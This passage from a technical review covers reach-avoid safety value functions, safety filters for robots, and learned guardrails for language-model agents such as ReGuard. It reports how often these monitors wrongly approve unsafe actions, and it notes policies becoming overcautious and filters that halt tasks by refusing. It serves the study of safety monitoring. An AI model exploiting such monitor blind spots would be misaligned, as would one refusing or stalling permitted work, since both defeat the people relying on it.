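and solve an ordinary reach-avoid problem. If failure is unavoidable from a target state, V is negative there, so arriving in that state no longer counts as success. The stored numbers matter only for the policy. In the proof, the robot follows the reach-avoid policy until going further would lower the lowest of three numbers, namely the two stored margins and V. From then on, whenever the reach-avoid action would lower this number, the robot takes the safest action instead.

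The same paper considers tasks with two targets that the robot may visit in either order. Here too, a memoryless policy can fail in a deterministic system, because the correct move at a junction between the targets depends on which one the robot has already visited.

The researchers built a learning algorithm on these results and compared it with ten others on a simulated hopping robot, a fighter jet, a wheeled robot and a running robot. Over 1,000 trajectories per test, their algorithm came first or second in every task. Most of the others often achieved one of the two objectives but seldom both.

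Sharpless and colleagues also added random noise to the running robot's speeds. Up to a moderate level of noise, their algorithm's best success rate at reaching a target and staying safe was 8 to 22 per cent above the runner-up's. At the highest level, all the algorithms did equally badly. Each setting had only three training runs. The theory does not cover these results, because with noise the algorithm averages over next states inside its equations, and they say that guarantees for this case need more work.

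### Recovering with the fewest further failures

Storing a failure does not by itself prevent the next one. The running minimum gives some actions the same score after a failure, and V does so before one. A sum of future costs separates the actions in both cases. In the example with the broken brakes, scraping the shelves adds to the total, so the robot takes the empty aisle. After a failure, each further failure also adds to the total.

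With a sum of rewards, the robot also doesn't need to remember the past to choose the best way to continue. The total reward of a trajectory is the reward so far plus the reward to come, and the robot's next actions can't change the first part.

But a sum can rank one deep failure as better than several shallow ones. Without discounting, three violations of depth 0.5 add up to 1.5, so they rank as worse than a single violation of depth 1. Ranking by the worst margin reverses that order. Which ranking is better depends on the harm. A designer might prefer three scratches to one broken arm, but prefer one brief overheating of a motor to hours of slightly milder overheating.

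Ganai and colleagues' 2023 method uses such a sum to recover from states where failure is unavoidable. To handle randomness, the method estimates p(x), the probability that even the safest policy will fail from state x. It weights the goal of maximising reward with no future cost by 1 − p(x), and the goal of minimising future cost by p(x).

They compared it with Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning, an earlier method that minimises the worst future violation when failure is unavoidable. In a simulated task where a robot had to press the right buttons and avoid moving obstacles, the earlier method earned slightly more reward but accumulated more than three times the violations. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the researchers ran the earlier one with their own estimate of p. Its cumulative violations were still very high, which suggests that minimising the worst violation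 instead of the sum was an important cause.

A standard method that used the sum everywhere, with a cap of zero on cumulative cost, had few violations but earned almost no reward. The policy also became overcautious when the estimate of p changed too fast or too slowly during training. If the estimate changes too fast, it follows the current policy's chance of failing instead of the safest policy's. If it changes too slowly, the weight on safety may grow very large in the meantime.

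### What larger states cost

A failure flag doubles the number of states, and a budget of Δ failures multiplies it by Δ + 1. A running minimum can multiply it by the number of levels the margin has. For the simulated car of Tabbara and colleagues, a flag would raise the number of cells from 1.7 million to 3.4 million. A running minimum stored at 100 levels would raise it to less than 170 million, because the running minimum can never be above the current margin. Wang and colleagues round the rewards so that their budget takes a manageable number of values.

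Some scores need far more memory than a single number, and in the worst case the method of Nägele and colleagues has to store every reward since the start. But they show that a fixed number of stored values is enough for a large class of scores. The minimum and maximum need one each, and the ratio of average return to variability needs three.

A neural network does not store a separate entry for each state, so a few extra inputs take up little space. The main difficulty is training, because the network has to see the same physical state with many different pasts. To handle this, So and colleagues start each run with a random budget, but someone has to choose the range. They also have to search for the right budget at every state the robot visits, or train another network to predict it.

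Rewards based on new lows can also slow learning, since most steps earn exactly zero. Nägele and colleagues saw a related problem in optimisation tasks lasting many hundreds of steps, where the agent was rewarded only for beating its best result so far. Learning was slow at first, possibly because the agent received no reward for almost the entire trajectory. They suggest starting with short trajectories and lengthening them during training.

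The number of possible pasts also grows quickly with the number of targets. A robot that must visit ten places in any order has to store which of 1,024 possible combinations it has visited so far. Breaking the task into smaller value functions, as Sharpless and colleagues do for two objectives, avoids solving one very large problem but requires extra networks. Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to longer tasks such as deliveries. They arrange the smaller value functions in a graph and train a single representation for the whole graph.

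## How well does the method work in robots and AI agents?

Robots and AI agents mostly use safety values through a safety filter. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter as a monitor that scores each proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies an alternative, and a rule for switching between them. A single learned function, Q(x, u), can provide all three. It gives the highest minimum safety margin that the system can still achieve after taking action u in state x. The filter replaces any action whose Q is zero or negative with the action whose Q is highest.

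The filter works the same way whether the proposed action comes from a person with a joystick, a learned policy or a language model. But it is only as reliable as Q, and a learned Q contains errors. Engineers often allow for these by raising the threshold above zero. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses thresholds of 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on a real robot arm.

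A switching filter does nothing until the system is about to leave the safe set, then takes over completely. If the task keeps pushing a robot towards the edge, the robot may jerk back and forth. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, adjust the action gradually instead. Their program learns the value and how fast each action would change it. It then picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

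(rate of change of V) + αV ≥ 0

where α is a positive number that the user chooses. The value may fall quickly while it is high, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as the value does. With α = 0.5 per second, the car with a safety value of 26 metres may lose up to 13 metres of value a second, which is about what it loses if the driver carries on at 30 mph. At a value of 2 metres the limit is 1 metre a second, so a car still going at 30 mph must be braking hard.

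If the exact undiscounted value is zero or more, some action meets this condition. So when the filter cannot find one, either the robot has left the safe set or the learned estimates are wrong. After training, Kim and Kim counted such cases in a million filter calls per system. They found none for a sliding point and two kinds of pendulum, but for a simulated hopping robot they found them in 0.2343 per cent of calls.

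### How often learned values are wrong

The most dangerous error is to call an unsafe state safe, because the filter then doesn't step in. The networks that Hsu and colleagues trained in 2021 often made this error. For their two simulated cars, they removed it by checking each proposed action before the car took it. The check simulates the action followed by the learned policy. If the car reaches its target safely in this simulation, it may take the action. If not, it follows the learned policy, which an earlier check has shown to succeed from there.

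The false success rate fell to zero, but this was guaranteed because the prediction and the outcome came from the same simulation. False failures remained, at rates of 4.8 and 2.5 per cent, because simulating the learned policy cannot show that a better policy would have succeeded.

A simulation also tests only the moves that the simulated opponent tries. In the game where one car chases another, Hsu and colleagues took starting positions from which the fleeing car had won in simulation, then tried 59,049 sequences of moves for the pursuer. From 33 per cent of these positions, the pursuer could win with at least one of the sequences.

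Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, report much lower error rates for a robot arm that learned by imitation to pick up sweets. Their margin combines three scores that measure whether the object is in view, looks familiar and is well placed for grasping. The table compares their results with others.

| System | Source | Unsafe cases called safe | Safe cases called unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated cars | Hsu and colleagues | 6.6% and 7.9% | 5.1% and 2.5% |
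| Simulated moon lander | Hsu and colleagues | 20% | 4% |
| Game between two cars | Hsu and colleagues | 23.3% | 6.7% |
| Simulated car, exact position given | Nakamura and colleagues | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Simulated car, camera images | Nakamura and colleagues | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Robot arm picking up sweets | Ahmed and Begum | 0.84% | 1.58% |
| Language model steering a simulated car | Pandya and colleagues | 44% | 1% |

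These tests differ too much to show a trend. Ahmed and Begum also address an easier question than the others, because they predict whether the arm's existing policy will succeed, not whether any policy could. They ran that policy about 500 times per task in a simulation built from photographs, then trained the network to predict, at each moment, the lowest margin from that moment to the end of the run.

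Looking ahead still helped in states where the current margin seemed fine but the run later failed. In those states, the learned value separated safe from unsafe states about three times as well as the current margin did.

Recovery depends on the slope of the value function as well as its sign. TAIL-Safe corrects a bad action by nudging it in the direction that raises Q. An ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier detected unsafe states almost as well as TAIL-Safe's value, but its output was so flat around them that nudging worked only 6.9 per cent of the time. Nudging always worked with TAIL-Safe's value, which was shaped to slope towards good actions.

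On the real arm, success rose from 25 to 100 per cent for picking up sweets and from 20 to 100 per cent for moving an object to a bowl, with 50 runs per condition. These results hold for objects shifted by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 30 degrees. Beyond that, the value becomes unreliable. The simulation also modelled contact somewhat too favourably, and predicted success for 8 per cent of the grasps that failed in reality. The humanoid robot in *λ-Reachability* had far higher error rates on real hardware than in simulation.

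### One value for the task and for safety

A separate filter protects a policy that knows nothing about safety, and this can cost a lot of reward. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* combines the task and safety in one value. Without its opponent, the equation is

Q(x, u) = (1 − γ) min{ r(x, u), K l(x) } + γ min{ r(x, u) + E[max over u′ of Q(x′, u′)], Y(x, u) }

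Here r is the reward, which is never negative, and K is a positive number that scales the margin. Y is the discounted safety value, on the same scale, of the policy that always picks the action with the highest Q.

Y caps Q. If Y and the scaled margin are high enough, both minimums equal their first expression and the equation becomes r + γE[max Q], the ordinary Bellman equation. If an action leads to failure, Y should be negative and keep Q low, however much reward follows. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot earns 1 at every step, which would ordinarily be worth 10. If Y is −20, Q is at most 0.1 − 18 = −17.9.

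But if Y is only −0.05, Q can be as high as 0.055, and the action looks acceptable. K must therefore be large enough to make failures count. It must also keep the cap from reducing the value of safe actions, for which the paper gives a sufficient size:

K = (2 − γ)R / ((1 − γ)δ)

R is the highest possible reward, and δ is the lowest safety value, measured with K = 1, among policies that stay in the safe set. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, K is 1,010, and it grows without limit as δ approaches zero. Like a penalty in a sum of rewards, K has to be large enough, but according to the paper, a very large K can make training unstable. In practice, engineers therefore have to tune it.

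The update for Q is a contraction when Y is fixed, and so is the update for Y when the policy is fixed. The proof does not extend to both updates together, because a tiny change in Q can switch the policy and change Y abruptly. The program therefore updates Y much faster than Q. For finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that if Q already comes close to separating the actions that keep the system in the safe set from those that may not, learning preserves this separation. With a large enough K, learning then converges to the highest reward that a safe policy can earn. The theorem does not show that learning reaches such a Q from an arbitrary start.

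Both updates average over the possible next states, which can give a positive value to an action that fails half the time, as the oil patch showed. The theorem still guarantees safety with probability 1 because it assumes that Y is clearly negative for any action that might take the system out of the safe set. The paper explains that this assumption does not follow from its equation. It is false for driving onto the oil, where Y would be 1 with K = 1. It can also be false when failure comes late, because discounting can give a positive value to a state from which failure is inevitable. The guarantee therefore covers only systems in which Y stays clearly negative for these risky actions despite averaging and discounting.

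The researchers tested a neural version, which loses the strict guarantee, on 11 simulated tasks with an adversary that disturbed the robot. They compared it with a separate safety filter and with three methods that cap cumulative cost, each with the cap set to zero. They tested each method 1,500 times on each task.

The joint method's average cost never exceeded 0.03 per run. Each of the cumulative-cost methods averaged at least 0.9 on at least one task, and one averaged 153. The joint method also earned the highest average reward on six of the 11 tasks. On four others, the methods that earned more also had more violations, and on the remaining task, balancing a pendulum, the best methods practically tied. The separate filter was nearly as safe, with an average cost of at most 0.35, but it earned less than the joint method on ten tasks. On one hopping task, it earned about 1,170, compared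 with 3,267 for the joint method.

Jiang and colleagues combine the two goals differently for cars that swerve on slippery roads. They learn a safety value from recordings of extreme driving in real vehicles and use it as the cost in constrained reinforcement learning. In simulation and on a real vehicle, their method reached the goal more often and kept larger margins than the comparison methods.

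### Safety values from camera images

Some failures are easy to see but hard to write down as a distance, such as spilling a bag of sweets. Nakamura and colleagues learn the margin from images in three stages:

- They train a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how the robot's actions will change them.
- They label images that show a failure, and train a classifier to give negative scores to these and positive scores to the rest.
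- They use the classifier's score as the margin and solve the discounted safety equation inside the world model's predictions.

The sign of such a margin has a clear meaning, but its size is a classifier's score and not a distance.

The first test used a simulated car whose exact safety value could be computed. Out of 250 starting states where safety was possible, the image-based policy kept the car safe in 240, and a policy that knew the car's exact position did so in 246. When the world model was trained only on driving straight and turning left, the filter also labelled states unsafe if the car needed to turn right to avoid the obstacle. A learned safety value therefore reflects only the best policy that the world model can represent.

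In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it was allowed to touch and tilt but not topple. In one example, the filter detected at step 14 that the red blocks were bound to fall, while the classifier detected no failure until step 28. Without the filter, a policy trained with a reward for lifting and a penalty for toppling knocked over a block in 36 per cent of 50 runs. With the filter, it toppled one in 20 per cent of runs and lifted the green block in all the others.

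An alternative filter based on the estimated risk of failure was very sensitive to its risk limit. With a limit of 0.1, a block fell in 28 per cent of runs. Lowering the limit to 0.05 reduced this only to 22 per cent, and the arm left the task unfinished in 70 per cent of runs.

The researchers then tested the filter on a real robot arm with an open bag of Skittles. They used 1,300 recorded attempts, including 150 deliberate spills. A policy trained on bad grasps spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet. A policy trained on good grasps spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

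### Guardrails for language-model agents

Filters for language models usually classify text and refuse anything that looks harmful. Pandya and colleagues point out that refusing can be dangerous, for example if a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle. They define failure by what happens in the world and train a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with the discounted safety equation. The result, ReGuard, can check other language models without access to their internal workings.

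In the driving test, the model reads a text description of the car's position, heading and surroundings, then chooses to steer left, right or straight. The table shows the results when each guardrail steered at every step.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Network given the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdict on each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
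| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The third guardrail did badly because the verdicts were poor. When the network in the first row supplied the verdicts instead, success rose to 81.9 per cent. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were not trained for the task and are no longer the strongest models, so the results don't show how well a current general model would do.

ReGuard was much better at steering than at predicting whether it could recover. It approved 44 per cent of the actions from which it then failed to recover. It almost never rejected an action after which safety was still possible, so nearly all its errors were approvals of unsafe actions.

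The researchers also trained a version of Llama Guard, an existing filter for language models, to predict whether a car would collide at the next step. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping the car ended the simulation. In these tests, cars reached the goal no more often than they did without the filter. Pairing it with the fallback policy that had succeeded 81.9 per cent of the time helped little, because the warning came only one step before a collision.

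In the shopping test, an agent had to get a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the untrained Llama models with four or five. With only eight carts, a difference of two or three is weak evidence. The test is also closer to the terminal-set task than to the safety problem, because success depends only on the total at checkout. In the paper's example, the cart starts over budget, so its worst margin is negative whatever the agent does.

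In the third test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model, and gave advice only when the driver's intended action looked unsafe. The researchers supplied the steering direction, so ReGuard only had to word the advice persuasively. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent, and ReGuard gave advice on 62 per cent of steps. When the driver responded only to advice that sounded urgent, safe arrivals rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent.

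### What these systems know of the past

None of these image or language systems observes the true state. Pandya and colleagues estimate it from a limited window of recent observations and actions. For a language model, this window can be as long as the context window. The world model for the Skittles arm predicts from the last three frames, or a fifth of a second at 15 frames per second.

A failure outside the window affects the value only if its effects are still visible. Spilled sweets stay on the table, so the classifier keeps detecting a failure while they are in the camera's view. If someone sweeps them up, the value recovers as if nothing had happened. The text in the driving test describes the car's current position and surroundings, so it would not include an earlier collision unless an engineer added a flag for it.

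Missing history can also make the safety value wrong. If a person steps behind a shelf and the robot's window no longer includes them, the robot may treat the space behind the shelf as empty. Two situations that look the same to the robot can then have different true safety values. Pandya and colleagues note that a cautious system would require every situation consistent with its observations to be safe, but their method uses a single estimate.

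Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, keep track of the uncertainty instead. They pair the physical state x with a belief b, which gives the probability of each task or environment that the system might be in. The belief starts from known frequencies, and each new observation updates it by Bayes' rule. The safety value is the highest probability of never failing, and satisfies

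V(x, b) = s(x) × the maximum over u of E[V(x′, b′)]

where s(x) is again 1 outside the failure set and 0 inside it.

If a robot does not know whether the floor is wet, its value at a given place and speed is lower when its last few stops took longer than usual. Unlike the adversarial equation, this one treats the floor's grip as unknown but fixed, so the robot can learn it. A policy that maximises this value may test the brakes before the robot needs them.

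The belief contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future, but it does not record past failures for their own sake. Exact beliefs are also usually too hard to compute, so Li and colleagues train a network to summarise the history of states, actions, rewards and margins.

The tests used a simulated running robot with a speed limit. In one set of tasks, the robot had to run forwards or backwards, and in the other it had to match a target speed that was sometimes above the limit. It had to work out the task from experience. The method kept violations near zero, which a standard method that caps expected cost did not, and it still earned competitive rewards. However, the speed limit was the same for every task in a set, and only the reward changed. The tests therefore did not include a case like the wet floor, where the same physical state is safe under one belief and unsafe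 under another.
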